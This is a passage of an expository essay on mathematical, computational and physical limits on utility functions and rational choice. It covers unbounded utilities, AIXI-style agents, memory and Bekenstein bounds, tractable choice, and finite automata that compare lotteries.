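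Now suppose the utility function is computable and unbounded. For each program, there is a hypothesis under which the environment runs that program and then returns the first number whose utility is at least as large, in absolute value, as the program's output. On inputs the agent has already tried, the environment returns the known results. The probability of each such hypothesis has a lower bound that is computable, so the programs' outputs exceed the reciprocal of that bound infinitely often. The product of probability and utility is therefore at least 1 in absolute value for infinitely many hypotheses, and the expected utility series cannot converge.

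Expected utility still fails to converge if an unbounded utility function grows slowly. If utility is the logarithm of the number that comes back, a slightly longer program can produce a number large enough to offset the logarithm. Expected utility always converges when utility is bounded, so de Blanc concludes that, with these beliefs, a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

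The 2009 version extends the result to an agent that acts and receives a perception at every time step, without end, and whose utility depends on the whole sequence of perceptions. De Blanc calls this assumption philosophically questionable, because it is like caring about one's perceptions of family and friends instead of the people themselves. The theorem doesn't require the utility function to be computable. It applies if a program can find opening sequences of perceptions that guarantee a utility above any given level. The expected utility of every policy, or rule for choosing actions, is then either infinite or undefined. If a program can also find openings that guarantee a utility below any given level, every policy's expected utility is undefined. In both cases, the agent can't use expected utility to choose between policies.

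The argument about openings proves that a computable utility function is bounded if each perception is one of finitely many signals, so its expectations converge. But the theorem covers the doubling prize when someone else controls the button and the agent sees only whether they press it. That utility function is discontinuous, because never pressing is worth 0, but a program that sees the first press on day t can compute the utility, 2^t.

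De Blanc suggests that the agent could avoid this problem by having a bounded utility function, considering fewer hypotheses, or caring about something other than its perceptions. It could also have an uncomputable utility function, such as the Kolmogorov complexity of its perceptions, which is the length of the shortest program that produces them. He says this utility is unbounded but every policy has a finite expected utility.

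That is true of the sample beliefs in his paper, where the nth program has a weight of 2^−n, because the nth program is only about log₂ n bits long and so the utilities grow far more slowly than the weights shrink. It is false if a hypothesis whose shortest program has k bits gets a weight of about 2^−k. For each whole number n, one hypothesis is that the perceptions spell out n and then repeat a single symbol forever. We can describe n in about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits, so the product of weight and utility is at least a constant times 1/(n log₂ n). The sum over all n grows without limit, though very slowly. An uncomputable utility function can therefore avoid the divergence under some beliefs but not others.

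### An ideal agent with any continuous utility function

Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as an idealised generally intelligent agent. It considers every environment whose probabilities a program can approach from below, gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions, and picks the policy with the highest expected total reward. Wyeth and Hutter replace the total reward with any continuous utility function over histories. Because the agent has finitely many possible actions and perceptions, every such function is bounded, so de Blanc's divergence cannot arise.

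They prove that an optimal policy exists. The argument resembles the one for a best history, but uses a sequence of policies whose expected utilities approach the highest possible value. The agent has only finitely many actions in each situation, so infinitely many of the policies choose the same one there. Combining these shared actions gives a policy that reaches the highest value. The proof needs continuity, as the reward for waiting shows.

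Defining expected utility takes some care because many hypotheses leave some probability unassigned. Suppose a hypothesis gives probability 0.5 to an opening and 0.2 to each of its two possible continuations. The remaining 0.1 is assigned to neither, and no algorithm can filter out every hypothesis with such a gap. One interpretation is that the history may end there, meaning that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter find it just as natural to treat the gap as ignorance about what comes next. They calculate expected utility with a Choquet integral, which in this setting assigns the missing probability to the worst continuation.

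How the agent interprets missing predictions can change what it does. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 1/2 chance that the hypothesis predicts nothing further, not even that reward. The reward on day t is multiplied by 2^−t. Always taking the safe action is worth 1. If missing predictions mean death, always taking the risky action is worth only 2/3. If they mean ignorance and 1 is the smallest possible reward, the worst continuation still gives 1 a day. The risky policy is then worth 4/3 under the Choquet integral, and the agent should prefer it. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two calculations agree when no reward is negative and 0 is a possible reward.

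Their main theorem on computability concerns the ignorance interpretation. It assumes that the utility function is continuous and never negative, and that programs can approximate from below both the utilities and the probabilities that result from a policy in an environment. A program can then also approximate the policy's expected utility from below. The same holds for the highest expected utility that any policy can achieve, provided that a program can approximate the environment's probabilities from below. On the death interpretation, this can fail when rewards may be negative. For example, if we reverse the sign of a set of nonnegative rewards that includes 0, we can typically approximate the expected utility only from above.

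Even with a bounded, computable utility function, the theorem guarantees only that this ideal agent can approximate its expected utilities from below, as we can with Ω. Given enough time, it can confirm that a policy's expected utility exceeds a particular fraction, if it does, but it has no general way to confirm that one policy is better than another. If the lower bounds for two policies are currently 0.61 and 0.58, the second may still overtake the first, because further computation could raise either bound by an unknown amount.

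Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that their theorem doesn't directly improve on an earlier result by Jan Leike and Hutter about approximating AIXI. Leike and Hutter showed that a program can output a series of guesses at what a nearly optimal policy would do, and that these guesses eventually stop changing. However, the program cannot in general determine whether its latest guess is final.

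## How many values a bounded memory can hold

The agents in the last section could use as much memory and time as they needed. A physical agent has a limited number of bits of memory, which rules out some utility functions that a Turing machine could easily compute.

### Counting memory states

A memory of n bits has 2^n states. Suppose an agent looks at an outcome once, judges its value, and later has to act on that judgement using only its memory. If there are more than 2^n possible outcomes, each with a different utility, at least two of them leave its memory in the same state, and from then on it treats them alike.

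With 3 bits, for example, the agent has 8 states. Suppose nine outcomes have utilities 0, 1/8, 2/8 and so on up to 1. Two of them must share a state, say the ones worth 5/8 and 6/8. The agent can keep the outcome it saw or swap it for an 11/16 chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. It should keep the outcome worth 6/8 and swap the one worth 5/8. But it makes the same choice for both because they share a state, so it gets one wrong.

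Each extra bit of memory doubles the number of values the agent can distinguish. Ten bits are enough for 1,024 evenly spaced values between 0 and 1, and 29 bits can record any utility in that range to within a billionth. This limit applies to values the agent has to hold in memory. An agent that can reread both options while choosing may need far fewer states, as the next section explains.

The agent also has to store its utility function, and n bits can distinguish at most 2^n functions. There are 10^d decimal fractions with d digits, so a memory that can hold any one of them needs at least d × log₂ 10 bits, or about 3.32d. A code can shorten some of these fractions, but not many. For any N, fewer than 2^(N−10) strings are more than ten bits shorter than N bits. So under any code, fewer than one in a thousand of 2^N possible values can have a description that short, which means most values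 are patternless.

### Size, digits and levels

The size of a utility, the length of its decimal expansion, and the number of utilities an agent must distinguish are separate matters.

Suppose an agent values C at 0, B at 1 and A at 10^100. Its threshold for B is 10^−100, so it recklessly gives up B for any gamble between A and C in which the chance of A is greater than that. These preferences take almost no memory to store, because the agent has only three levels to keep apart and 10^100 takes only six characters to write. A short program can name a far larger number.

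A threshold of π/4, or 0.785398…, has digits that never end or repeat, but a short program can compute it from the series 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …, whose running totals are alternately above and below π/4. The first 48 terms add up to about 0.7802, which is below π/4, so B is better than a 78% chance of A. Closer comparisons take more terms and more working memory, but the program stays the same length. Even a fraction with 10^130 digits can have a short description if the digits follow a rule, such as all being 3s.

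An agent that values a jar by the number of coins in it, up to a million, has 1,000,001 levels of utility. Each level is a whole number, and the agent can store any one of them in 20 bits.

Whether a value is computable doesn't determine whether an agent can store it precisely enough to use. The fraction with 10^130 patternless digits is computable, but storing it exactly takes about 3.3 × 10^130 bits, more than any physical memory can hold. Ω is uncomputable, but the 64 bits known for one machine fit on a single line and are enough to settle almost any choice an agent is likely to face.

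An agent could also store just the first N digits of the patternless fraction. It would then make a mistake only if a lottery's probability fell between the shortened value and the true one. Such a probability would agree with the fraction to about N digits, so a description of it much shorter than N digits would also give a short description of the fraction's first N digits. Patternless digits have no short description, so an agent that stores a million digits makes no mistakes about lotteries whose descriptions are much shorter than that.

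### What physics allows

In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit on how much information a body can hold, given its energy and size. Bekenstein (2008), in *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, writes it as

S ≤ 2πER/(ħc),

where S is the body's entropy, E is its total energy, including the energy of its mass, and R is the radius of a sphere that it fits inside. The constant c is the speed of light and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. Entropy here is the natural logarithm of the number of states, so dividing it by ln 2 converts it to bits. With E = mc², this gives

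number of bits ≤ 2πcmR/(ħ ln 2) ≈ 2.58 × 10^43 × mR,

with the mass m in kilograms and R in metres. One kilogram inside a sphere with a radius of one metre can therefore hold at most about 2.58 × 10^43 bits, enough for about 7.8 × 10^42 decimal digits.

Bekenstein derived the limit by imagining an object lowered to the edge of a black hole and dropped in so that it adds as little energy as possible. The object's entropy can no longer be observed from outside, while the black hole's entropy grows by an amount that depends on the energy it gains. If the object held more entropy than the limit allows, total entropy would fall, violating a version of the second law of thermodynamics that includes black holes.

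The limit applies to complete, isolated bodies whose own gravity is weak. Bekenstein saw no remaining controversy for these bodies, but he discussed several proposed counterexamples. In one, Don Page imagined a sphere divided by perfectly conducting walls into n thin shells. A single photon could be in any of 3n states, so the entropy, ln 3n, would grow with n while the photon's average energy stayed about the same. Bekenstein replied that conducting walls need charged particles, and that including the energy of their mass raises the limit above 2n⁴, far more than ln 3n.

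According to *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018), the limit is still a conjecture. Counting the energy of the complete system removes many counterexamples, but it leaves the problem of defining the system's radius. The patternless fraction needs about 10^87 times as many bits as the limit allows for the one-kilogram body, so this uncertainty hardly matters in its case.

Gerard 't Hooft and Leonard Susskind proposed another limit, the holographic bound, which also covers bodies with strong gravity. It depends only on the radius, and is about 1.7 × 10^70 bits for a radius of one metre. Under this limit, a memory would need a radius of about 150 trillion light years to hold the patternless fraction.

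Seth Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* estimates how many bits could be stored in everything within the distance light could have travelled since the Big Bang, about 10 billion light years by his figure. He defined the number of bits as the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct quantum states available. The capacity would be largest if all the matter turned into radiation, so he calculated the entropy of that radiation and got about 10^90 bits. Storing that much would take every degree of freedom of every particle. He put the memory of all the world's computers in 2001 at no more than about 10^21 bits.

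If gravity can store information too, Lloyd's figure rises to about 10^120 bits. He got this figure by applying the holographic bound to the whole universe, working only to within about a factor of ten, and warned that an accurate count needs a quantum theory of gravity, which nobody yet has. Storing the patternless fraction would take more than 10 billion times as many bits as even this larger figure.

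Lloyd also estimated that the universe could have performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations since the Big Bang, because energy limits how quickly a physical system can change from one distinct state to another. A program that computes a utility function can therefore fit easily in memory but take too long to run.

### A value for every combination

Nobody is likely to value anything at a fraction with 10^130 patternless digits, but ordinary goods can reach the same physical limits even with very coarse values.

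Suppose a home buyer describes houses by 300 yes-or-no features, such as whether there is a garden, a gas cooker or a bus stop nearby. These features have 2^300 possible combinations, or about 2.04 × 10^90. If the value of each feature can depend in any way on the other 299, the buyer needs a separate table entry for every combination. Even if each entry is a single bit marking the house as acceptable or not, the table needs about twice as many bits as Lloyd estimates all the matter in the universe can hold. His estimate is rough, so a factor of two isn't decisive, but ten more features would make the table 1,024 times as long.

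| Memory | Capacity in bits | Yes-or-no features in a full table, at one bit per combination |
|---|---|---|
| a computer with 125 gigabytes | 10^12 | 39 |
| one kilogram within one metre, at Bekenstein's limit | 2.6 × 10^43 | 144 |
| all matter in the universe (Lloyd) | about 10^90 | about 299 |
| matter and gravity (Lloyd) | about 10^120 | about 399 |

The buyer can avoid the table by giving each feature a fixed number of points and adding up the points. With ten digits per feature, 300 features take about 10,000 bits. The buyer might also want to add or subtract points for certain pairs, for example because a garage matters less with a bus stop nearby. There are 44,850 pairs, so points for all the features and all the pairs take about 1.5 million bits, which is still very little memory.

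An additive function can make fine distinctions. If the first feature adds 1/2 to the utility, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, every combination has a different utility. The function then has 2^300 levels, but the buyer can record the utility of any house in 300 bits, one for each feature. The full table takes so much memory because its values follow no rule, and this is true even when it has only two levels.

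There are 2^(2^300) ways to mark every combination as acceptable or not, but a memory of 10^90 bits can represent at most 2^(10^90) of them. Even a memory made of all the matter in the universe could represent fewer than one in 2^(10^90) of these functions. A physical agent can therefore implement a utility function over hundreds of features only if the function is compressible, meaning it has a description far shorter than a full table.

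A utility function can be compressible without being even close to additive. A buyer could want only houses with an even number of the 300 features. The effect of each feature then depends on all the others, but the buyer can judge any house by going through the list and tracking a single bit, which records whether the count so far is even or odd.

### When choosing is harder than valuing

An agent with a simple rule for valuing each outcome may still take far too long to find the best one. Modibo Camara's *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2021) studies agents that make many decisions together, such as an investor buying dozens of assets or a shopper in a large grocery store. An outcome is a list of numbers (x₁, …, xₙ), such as the income from each asset or the quantity of each good. The agent chooses one option for each xᵢ, and the options may be lotteries that depend on the same chance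 events.

The agent can choose freely in each place, so the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of places. With 400 places and two options in each, there are only 800 options to list, but about 2.6 × 10^120 combinations. By Lloyd's estimate, that is more than the number of elementary operations the universe could have performed, so the agent cannot evaluate the combinations one by one.

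If utility is additively separable, meaning it is the sum of a separate value for each place, the agent can choose the better option in each place without considering the other places. This takes only 800 evaluations. Camara calls it narrow choice bracketing.

This method can do badly for other utility functions. In one of Camara's examples, an agent can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils, so its utility is the largest of the quantities x₁, x₂ and so on. For each kind of fruit, the agent chooses whether to receive one piece on heads or on tails, and the same coin toss applies to every kind. With two kinds of fruit, it should choose heads for one and tails for the other, which guarantees it a piece. But an agent that considers each fruit separately has no reason to prefer heads or tails, so it may choose heads for both and get nothing half the time.

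Camara's first theorem shows that a cleverer method won't solve this problem in general. It concerns choices with three properties:

- They are rational, which here means that they always maximise the expected value of some continuous utility function.
- They are tractable, which means that a Turing machine can make them in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the menu's description.
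- They are symmetric, which means that the agent doesn't care which place a number is in. A dollar from one asset is as good as a dollar from another.

If P ≠ NP, the utility function behind any such choices must be additively separable. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that for some problems, a program can check a proposed solution quickly but no program can find one quickly. Nobody has proved it, but Camara cites a 2018 poll in which 88% of theoretical computer scientists believed it.

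When an investor cares only about total income, income from different assets is interchangeable, so the theorem requires utility to be a sum of separate values for each asset. A function of total income can be such a sum only if it increases linearly. Unless P = NP, an investor who dislikes risk therefore has no tractable way to maximise expected utility on every menu.

### Turning logic into fruit

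Camara proves the theorem by showing that an agent with any other symmetric utility function could quickly solve a problem that computer scientists believe is hard. The fruit example shows how. The hard problem is to make as many as possible of a list of statements true, where each statement has the form "this or that". Take three statements about v and w, each of which can be true or false:

1. v or w
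2. not v, or w
3. not v, or not w

We turn these into a menu with two kinds of fruit and a random draw of 1, 2 or 3. The choice about apples stands for whether v is true, and the choice about pears stands for whether w is true. Each option gives one piece of fruit if the number drawn is that of a statement the option makes true.

| Option | Pays one piece of fruit when the draw is |
|---|---|
| apples, "v is true" | 1 |
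| apples, "v is false" | 2 or 3 |
| pears, "w is true" | 1 or 2 |
| pears, "w is false" | 3 |

A second piece of fruit adds no utility, so the agent's expected utility is the proportion of statements that its choices make true. The best pair of choices is "v is false" and "w is true", which makes all three statements true, so the agent gets fruit on every draw. With any of the other three pairs, it gets fruit on only two draws out of three.

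We can quickly translate any list of such statements into a menu this way. So if the agent could always find the best combination quickly, it could also quickly find the largest number of statements that can be true together. Unless P = NP, no program can do this quickly for every list.

To prove the general theorem, Camara shows that every symmetric utility function that isn't additively separable has two places and two numbers a and b such that, with the other places held fixed, the utilities of (a, a) and (b, b) have a different sum from the utilities of (a, b) and (b, a). If utility is the square of total income, for example, and a and b are 0 and 1, the first sum is 0 + 4 and the second is 1 + 1. Camara uses this difference to build menus whose best combination gives the largest or smallest number of statements that can be true. Finding either number is hard if P ≠ NP.

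In the terms of the second section, an agent can easily calculate this kind of utility function but cannot quickly match it exactly on every menu, because the menus can be too large. When choosing between two lotteries, the agent can work out both expected utilities, and for the fruit example this is quick. The theorem shows that the agent cannot always find its most preferred combination quickly. Because the VNM axioms concern comparisons between two lotteries at a time, the theorem doesn't show that the agent lacks a preference between them.

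### Values that interact a little

Goods in a shop are usually not interchangeable, so Camara's second theorem drops symmetry. It allows only limited interaction between places. Two places interact if utility can't be written as the sum of one part that ignores the first place and another that ignores the second. To measure the interaction, we draw a dot for each place and connect the dots of places that interact. We then delete dots or merge connected ones until every remaining dot is connected to every other. The Hadwiger number is the largest number of dots that can remain.

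According to the theorem, if an agent's choices are rational and tractable, the Hadwiger number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of places. Camara calls this Hadwiger separability. The proof assumes the non-uniform exponential time hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. This is roughly the assumption that solving certain logic problems takes exponential time, even with a limited amount of advance information that depends only on the length of the problem.

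A consumer deciding where to live and what to buy can meet this condition. Snow boots are more useful in Chicago and petrol is more useful in Los Angeles, so the value of every product depends on the location. But if the products don't affect each other's value directly, each product's dot connects only to the location's dot, and the Hadwiger number stays the same however many products there are. The consumer can work out the best purchases for each location and then compare the locations. With three locations and 299 products, each with two options, this takes 1,794 evaluations instead of about 3 × 10^90.

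Conversely, if utility is Hadwiger separable and a program can calculate it quickly, an agent can maximise expected utility in reasonable time, though it may need advance information that depends on the number of places. Camara proves this only for menus that allow a free choice in every place. A budget, for example, links the choices and can make the problem harder.

*Tractable Choice*, a short summary by Camara from 2023, answers the objection that people are not Turing machines. The theorems only require that people cannot efficiently solve problems that computer scientists believe to be fundamentally hard. If someone could quickly make the choices that the theorems rule out, we could use that person to solve those problems.

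Another objection is that the theorems focus on the worst case. A program might find the best option within a minute on 99% of menus and take a year on the rest. An agent could run it for a minute and, if it hadn't finished, settle for a worse option. Camara agrees that this may be reasonable, but points out that it isn't rational in the standard sense, which requires the best choice every time.

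The theorems also describe how computing time grows as menus get longer, so they don't prove that any particular menu is too hard. A program can store the right answers for any finite set of menus in advance, but memory limits then become a constraint, because the number of possible menus also grows exponentially with their length.

An agent whose true values interact too much can still do fairly well if it gives up on maximising exactly. In the fruit example, it can make its choices one at a time, always taking the option that adds most to its expected utility. This is quick and guarantees at least half of the best possible expected utility. But Camara proves, under an assumption between the other two in strength, that for many objectives no tractable method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result while also exactly maximising the expected value of some continuous utility function.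 An agent with limited time may therefore serve its own values better if it breaks the axioms.

### Goals of feasible complexity

Similar limits qualify the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) says that a very unintelligent system might not be able to have very complex motivations, because they would take a lot of memory to store and processing power to use. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, limits the thesis to goals "of feasible complexity". He excludes a goal that would take five planets' worth of material to describe, or twenty years to check each time the agent consulted it. The buyer's table for 300 features is excluded because of its size. A goal that depends on the exact value of Ω has a short description, but no method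 can check it in every case, however long the agent takes. Bostrom adds that an agent may have reason to discard part of its own utility function if storing or processing that part takes too many resources compared with the chance that it will ever make a difference. An agent that had stored a million digits of B's utility could free almost all of that memory by keeping only the first twenty, and its choices would be very unlikely to change.

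## Comparing lotteries with a fixed number of internal states

An agent that can see both options while it chooses doesn't have to remember their values, so it may need only a few memory states. A finite automaton can rank lotteries exactly by comparing them digit by digit, but only for some utility functions.

### A threshold of one third

Suppose A is worth 1, B is worth 1/3 and C is worth 0. An automaton must choose between B and a lottery that gives A with probability q and C otherwise. It reads the binary digits of q from left to right, and its state when the digits stop determines its choice. In binary, one third is 0.010101…, with the digits 01 repeating.

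The automaton compares q with one third digit by digit. While the digits agree, the comparison is open. The first digit that differs settles it. This takes four states:

| State | If the next digit is 0 | If the next digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Match-0: all digits agree so far, and one third has 0 next | go to Match-1 | go to Lottery |
| Match-1: all digits agree so far, and one third has 1 next | go to B | go to Match-0 |
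| Lottery: q is greater than one third | stay | stay |
| B: q is less than one third | stay | stay |

The automaton starts in Match-0. If q is 3/8, or 0.011 in binary, it moves to Match-1, back to Match-0 and then to Lottery, which is correct because 3/8 is greater than 1/3. If q is 5/16, or 0.0101, every digit matches and the automaton ends in Match-0. The binary expansion of 1/3 has more 1s after this point, so q is less than 1/3 and B is better. The automaton should therefore choose B if it is in either Match state when the digits end.

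If the digits of q never stop, the automaton stays in the Match states forever only when q is exactly one third. The agent is then indifferent, but the automaton can never report this.

### Why the threshold must be a fraction

Let u be any threshold between 0 and 1, and suppose a finite automaton correctly compares every q with u. If the first k digits of q match those of u, then whether q is greater than u depends on how the remaining digits of q compare with the remaining digits of u. Call the number formed by u's remaining digits a tail of u. In binary, the tails of 1/3 are 0.0101… and 0.1010…, or 1/3 and 2/3.

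If u has different tails at two places, say 0.41 and 0.66, some finite string of digits stands for a number between them, such as 0.1 in binary, which is one half. The lottery is better if q continues with this string from the first place, but B is better if q continues with it from the second. The automaton must therefore be in different states at the two places, because from the same state it would respond to the string in the same way.

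So an exact automaton needs at least one state for each distinct tail. If it has finitely many states, u can have only finitely many distinct tails, so the tails at two different places must be equal. The digits of u therefore repeat after the first of these places, which makes u rational.

Conversely, every fraction a/b has an exact automaton. We get the next tail by doubling the current one and dropping the whole part, so every tail can be written with denominator b. The fraction therefore has at most b different tails, and b + 2 states are enough.

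The tails of the square root of one half never repeat. The first few are 0.7071, 0.4142, 0.8284, 0.6569, 0.3137 and 0.6274. So no finite automaton can compare every q with this threshold, although a Turing machine can do it by squaring q and doubling the result.

This result also holds when chances are written as fractions instead of binary expansions. Schaeffer and Shallit (2011), in *The Critical Exponent is Computable for Automatic Sequences*, prove a version for an automaton that reads the numerator and denominator in parallel. To compare 3/8 with 1/3, for example, the automaton multiplies 3 by 3 and compares 9 with 8. Working from right to left, it never has to carry more than 2, so it needs only a few states. It can also recognise a tie, such as 2/6, which gives 6 on both sides. The paper shows that an automaton can perform this kind of test if and only if the threshold is rational.

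### Ranking any two lotteries

The same idea works for lotteries over any finite number of outcomes, as long as all the utilities are rational on some scale. We first multiply them by a common denominator to get whole numbers. In the example, this makes A worth 3, B worth 1 and C worth 0.

The automaton reads all the probabilities of both lotteries in parallel. It begins with the units digits, because a certain outcome has probability 1, and then moves to the halves, the quarters and so on. At each place it calculates d, the difference between the lotteries' digits for each outcome, multiplied by the outcome's utility and added up. It keeps a running difference R, which starts at 0, and updates it by the rule

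new R = 2 × old R + d.

Doubling is needed because each place is worth half as much as the one before it. R therefore measures the difference in expected utility so far, in units of the latest place.

For example, let the first lottery give A with probability 3/8, B with 1/8 and C with 1/2. The second gives A with probability 1/4, B with 1/2 and C with 1/4. The units digits are all 0, and C never affects d because C is worth 0.

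| Place | First lottery: A, B | Second lottery: A, B | d | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1/4 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 1/8 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 4 | 0 |

R ends at 0, so the agent is indifferent, which is correct because both lotteries have an expected utility of 1.25 on this scale. If the second lottery gave A with probability only 1/8, R would end at 3, and the first lottery would have the higher expected utility, by 3/8.

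The comparison is settled once R is far enough from zero. Let S be the sum of the absolute values of the utilities, which is 4 for utilities of 0, 1 and 3. At each place, d is between −S and S, so all later digits together can change the difference by at most S/2 + S/4 + S/8 + … = S, measured in units of the latest place. If R rises above S, the first lottery must be better, and if it falls below −S, the second must be better. The automaton therefore needs a state for each whole number from −S to S and two more for settled comparisons, which makes 2S + 3 states, or 11 in this example.

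This is an upper limit. Subtracting 1 from every utility gives −1, 0 and 2 without changing the agent's preferences. Their absolute values sum to 3, so 9 states are enough. Writing the probabilities in decimal instead of binary doesn't change the limit. The digits can be larger, but each place is worth a tenth of the one before it, and these effects cancel.

Together with the proof about tails, this shows that a finite automaton that reads lotteries in parallel can match the utility function exactly if and only if every normalised utility is rational. The result holds for any finite number of outcomes, provided the agent prefers at least one outcome to another.

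Computer scientists use running differences to compare endless streams of rewards. Suppose each day's reward counts for 1/d as much as the previous day's, where d is the discount factor. If d is 2, a stream of 0s and 1s is worth the same as a number with those binary digits. *Comparator automata in quantitative verification* (2018) considers streams of whole-number rewards below a fixed limit. It proves that a finite automaton can compare any two of them if the discount factor is a whole number, but not if it is a fraction such as 3/2. Repeatedly multiplying 1 by 3/2 gives fractions with ever larger denominators (3/2, 9/4, 27/8 and so on), so the running difference can take infinitely many values without becoming large enough to settle the comparison.

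An agent that values each day two thirds as much as the day before therefore has a utility function that a short program can compute but no agent with a fixed number of states can apply exactly. For whole-number discount factors, *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games* (2021) shows how to compare one stream with a fixed rational threshold. The number of states grows at most in proportion to the largest possible reward and to the number of digits in the threshold up to the end of its first repeating block.

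### Which utilities lie beyond b bits

An agent with b bits of working memory has 2^b states. If two of them record settled comparisons, the agent can match a threshold if and only if the threshold has at most 2^b − 2 tails. With three bits, it has eight states and can handle up to six tails. One seventh is 0.001001… in binary, which has three tails, so five states are enough. The binary expansion of one eleventh repeats every ten digits, so it has ten tails and needs 12 states, which requires four bits.

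The size of a threshold's denominator is a poor guide to how many states an agent needs. The fraction 1/1,023 also repeats every ten digits, so it needs no more states than 1/11. But 1/1,061 repeats only every 1,060 digits, slightly too many for an agent with ten bits to match it exactly. No agent with a finite number of bits can exactly match an irrational threshold. An agent with three bits can exactly match at most 384 thresholds between 0 and 1.

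For lotteries over several outcomes, b bits are enough if the utilities are whole numbers whose absolute values sum to at most 2^(b−1) − 2. With ten bits, the limit is 510.

Approximate matching takes little working memory. An automaton can compare the binary digits of q with the first 30 binary digits of the square root of one half and choose B if they all match. It loses at most a billionth in expected utility, and its 32 states fit in five bits, whereas storing a utility to within a billionth takes 29 bits. The automaton needs fewer bits because its transition table contains the threshold's digits, so its state only has to record how far it has read and whether the comparison is settled.

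That table also takes up space. An automaton that reads chances as decimal digits can match the fraction with 10^130 patternless digits exactly, and 432 bits are enough to record its current state. But its table has to contain all 10^130 digits, so physical limits on storage still rule it out.

### Reading one lottery after the other

These small automata depend on reading both lotteries at once. If the first lottery arrives in full before the second begins, no fixed number of states is enough, even for an agent that cares only about A and C.

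The automaton then has to store the first lottery's chance of A, which requires a separate state for each possible chance. For chances with ten binary digits, that is at least 1,024 states, and a chance can have any number of digits.

The problem remains even if the machine can go back and reread its input. Kramer (1967), in *An Impossibility Result Concerning the Theory of Decision-Making*, proved that no finite automaton can make all of an agent's choices if the agent's options fall into infinitely many levels of preference. In Alain Lewis's account of the theorem, each option has a description in a finite alphabet, and a menu is a finite list of descriptions on a tape. The automaton can move along the tape in both directions and must print the description of the best option.

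The proof starts from the fact that the automaton can treat a description in only finitely many ways. It enters the description at either end in some state, then either leaves at either end in some state or never leaves. With s states, there are at most (2s + 1)^(2s) patterns of entry and exit, or 625 for a machine with two states. Since there are infinitely many levels of preference, infinitely many options, all at different levels, must share one pattern.

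On any menu of two options from this group, the automaton passes back and forth between the descriptions in the same sequence of states. The number of symbols it prints is therefore the sum of a contribution from each description. Suppose x is better than both y and z. The answer is x on both the menu "x, y" and the menu "x, z", so y and z must contribute equally many symbols. Applying this across the group shows that infinitely many different options, each the best on some menu, have descriptions of the same length. This is a contradiction, because a finite alphabet has only finitely many descriptions of any one length.

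The automaton with 11 states also ranks options at infinitely many levels. Kramer's theorem doesn't apply to it because its tape carries the two lotteries side by side instead of in a list. Alain Lewis, who extended the theorem to Turing machines, was cautious about it for other reasons. He noted that finite automata are weak computing devices and that the theorem assumes an agent that can rank every pair of options.

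### How many states utility maximisation needs

When the number of options is finite, an automaton can choose from lists of them, and we can count the states it needs. *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality* (Salant, 2011) studies an automaton that reads a list one option at a time. It can stop and choose at any point, and it must choose when the list ends. It can respond to the current option without storing it in a state, so its states only have to record what came before.

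Salant proves that if there are n possible options and no ties, maximising utility takes exactly n − 1 states. The automaton records the best option it has seen so far. It needs no state for the best option of all, because it can stop and choose that one immediately. The starting state can also represent the worst option, because any other option on the list will replace it.

The number of states an agent needs depends on how many options it might meet, not on how precisely it values them. An agent with a threshold of the square root of one half is never indifferent between two different lotteries over A, B and C with rational probabilities. To choose from any list drawn from the 66 lotteries with probabilities in tenths, it needs 65 states. With probabilities in thousandths, there are 501,501 lotteries, and the agent needs 501,500 states, which fit in 19 bits.

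A much simpler rule is satisficing, which Herbert Simon proposed in 1955. The agent takes the first option that is good enough, or the last one on the list if none is. This needs a single state, and Salant shows that every one-state rule is a form of satisficing. But a satisficer's choice depends on the order of the list, because if two options are both good enough, it takes whichever comes first.

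Salant's main result is that every rule with fewer states than utility maximisation has this fault. For at least one pair of options, the agent's choice depends on which comes first. This is a framing effect, meaning that the choice changes with the way the options are presented. The proof supposes that order never matters for pairs and counts the states required:

1. The automaton can stop immediately after at most one opening option. If it stopped after both x and y, it would choose x from the list "x, y" and y from the list "y, x".
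2. Every other opening option must lead to its own state. Suppose a and b led to the same state, and the agent chooses a from the list "a, b". From that state, reading b makes the automaton choose a. On the list "b, b", it would then choose a, which isn't on the list.
3. At least n − 1 options therefore need a state each.

Some choice rules, such as always taking the second-best option to be polite, ignore the order of the list but do not maximise any preference. Salant proves that these rules need more states than utility maximisation, so a maximiser is the simplest agent in this model whose choices do not depend on that order.

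The order of options strongly affects what people choose. Salant cites a 1981 internal study by American Airlines in which travel agents booked the first flight on their screen 53% of the time and a flight from the first screen almost 92% of the time. The theorem gives one possible reason, since using the order saves memory, but the figures alone can't show that this was the cause. Salant also finds that, with only a few states, the rules with the highest expected utility are forms of satisficing in which the standard for "good enough" depends on the options seen so far. These rules tend to favour options near the start of the list, but moving a rejected option to the end can make the agent choose it.

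An agent with plenty of time can save far more memory by randomizing. In Safonov (2023), *Slow and Easy*, options come up repeatedly in random order, and the agent asks yes-or-no questions about each one. Suppose four options differ in which of two features they have, and the second feature matters more. In state 1, the agent checks the first feature. If the option has it, the agent moves to state 2, and otherwise it moves there with a small probability ε. In state 2, it checks the second feature. If the option has it, the agent chooses the option, and otherwise it does so with probability ε².

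As ε shrinks, the agent becomes almost certain to end up with the best option on the menu, because its attention nearly always moves on from worse options before it chooses them. Safonov measures complexity by the number of possible transitions between states, and this rule has six. An agent can separate m levels of preference with as few as 3 log₂ m transitions, with the logarithm rounded up. For 1,024 levels that is 30 transitions, whereas Salant's maximiser needs 1,023 states. So few transitions are enough only if the agent's questions suit its preferences, and choosing can be extremely slow. If ε is 0.01 and the agent's attention is as likely to move on as to stay, an option with only the second feature has to come up about 100 times on average before the agent takes it, and an option with neither feature about 500,000 times.

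### When the input is continuous

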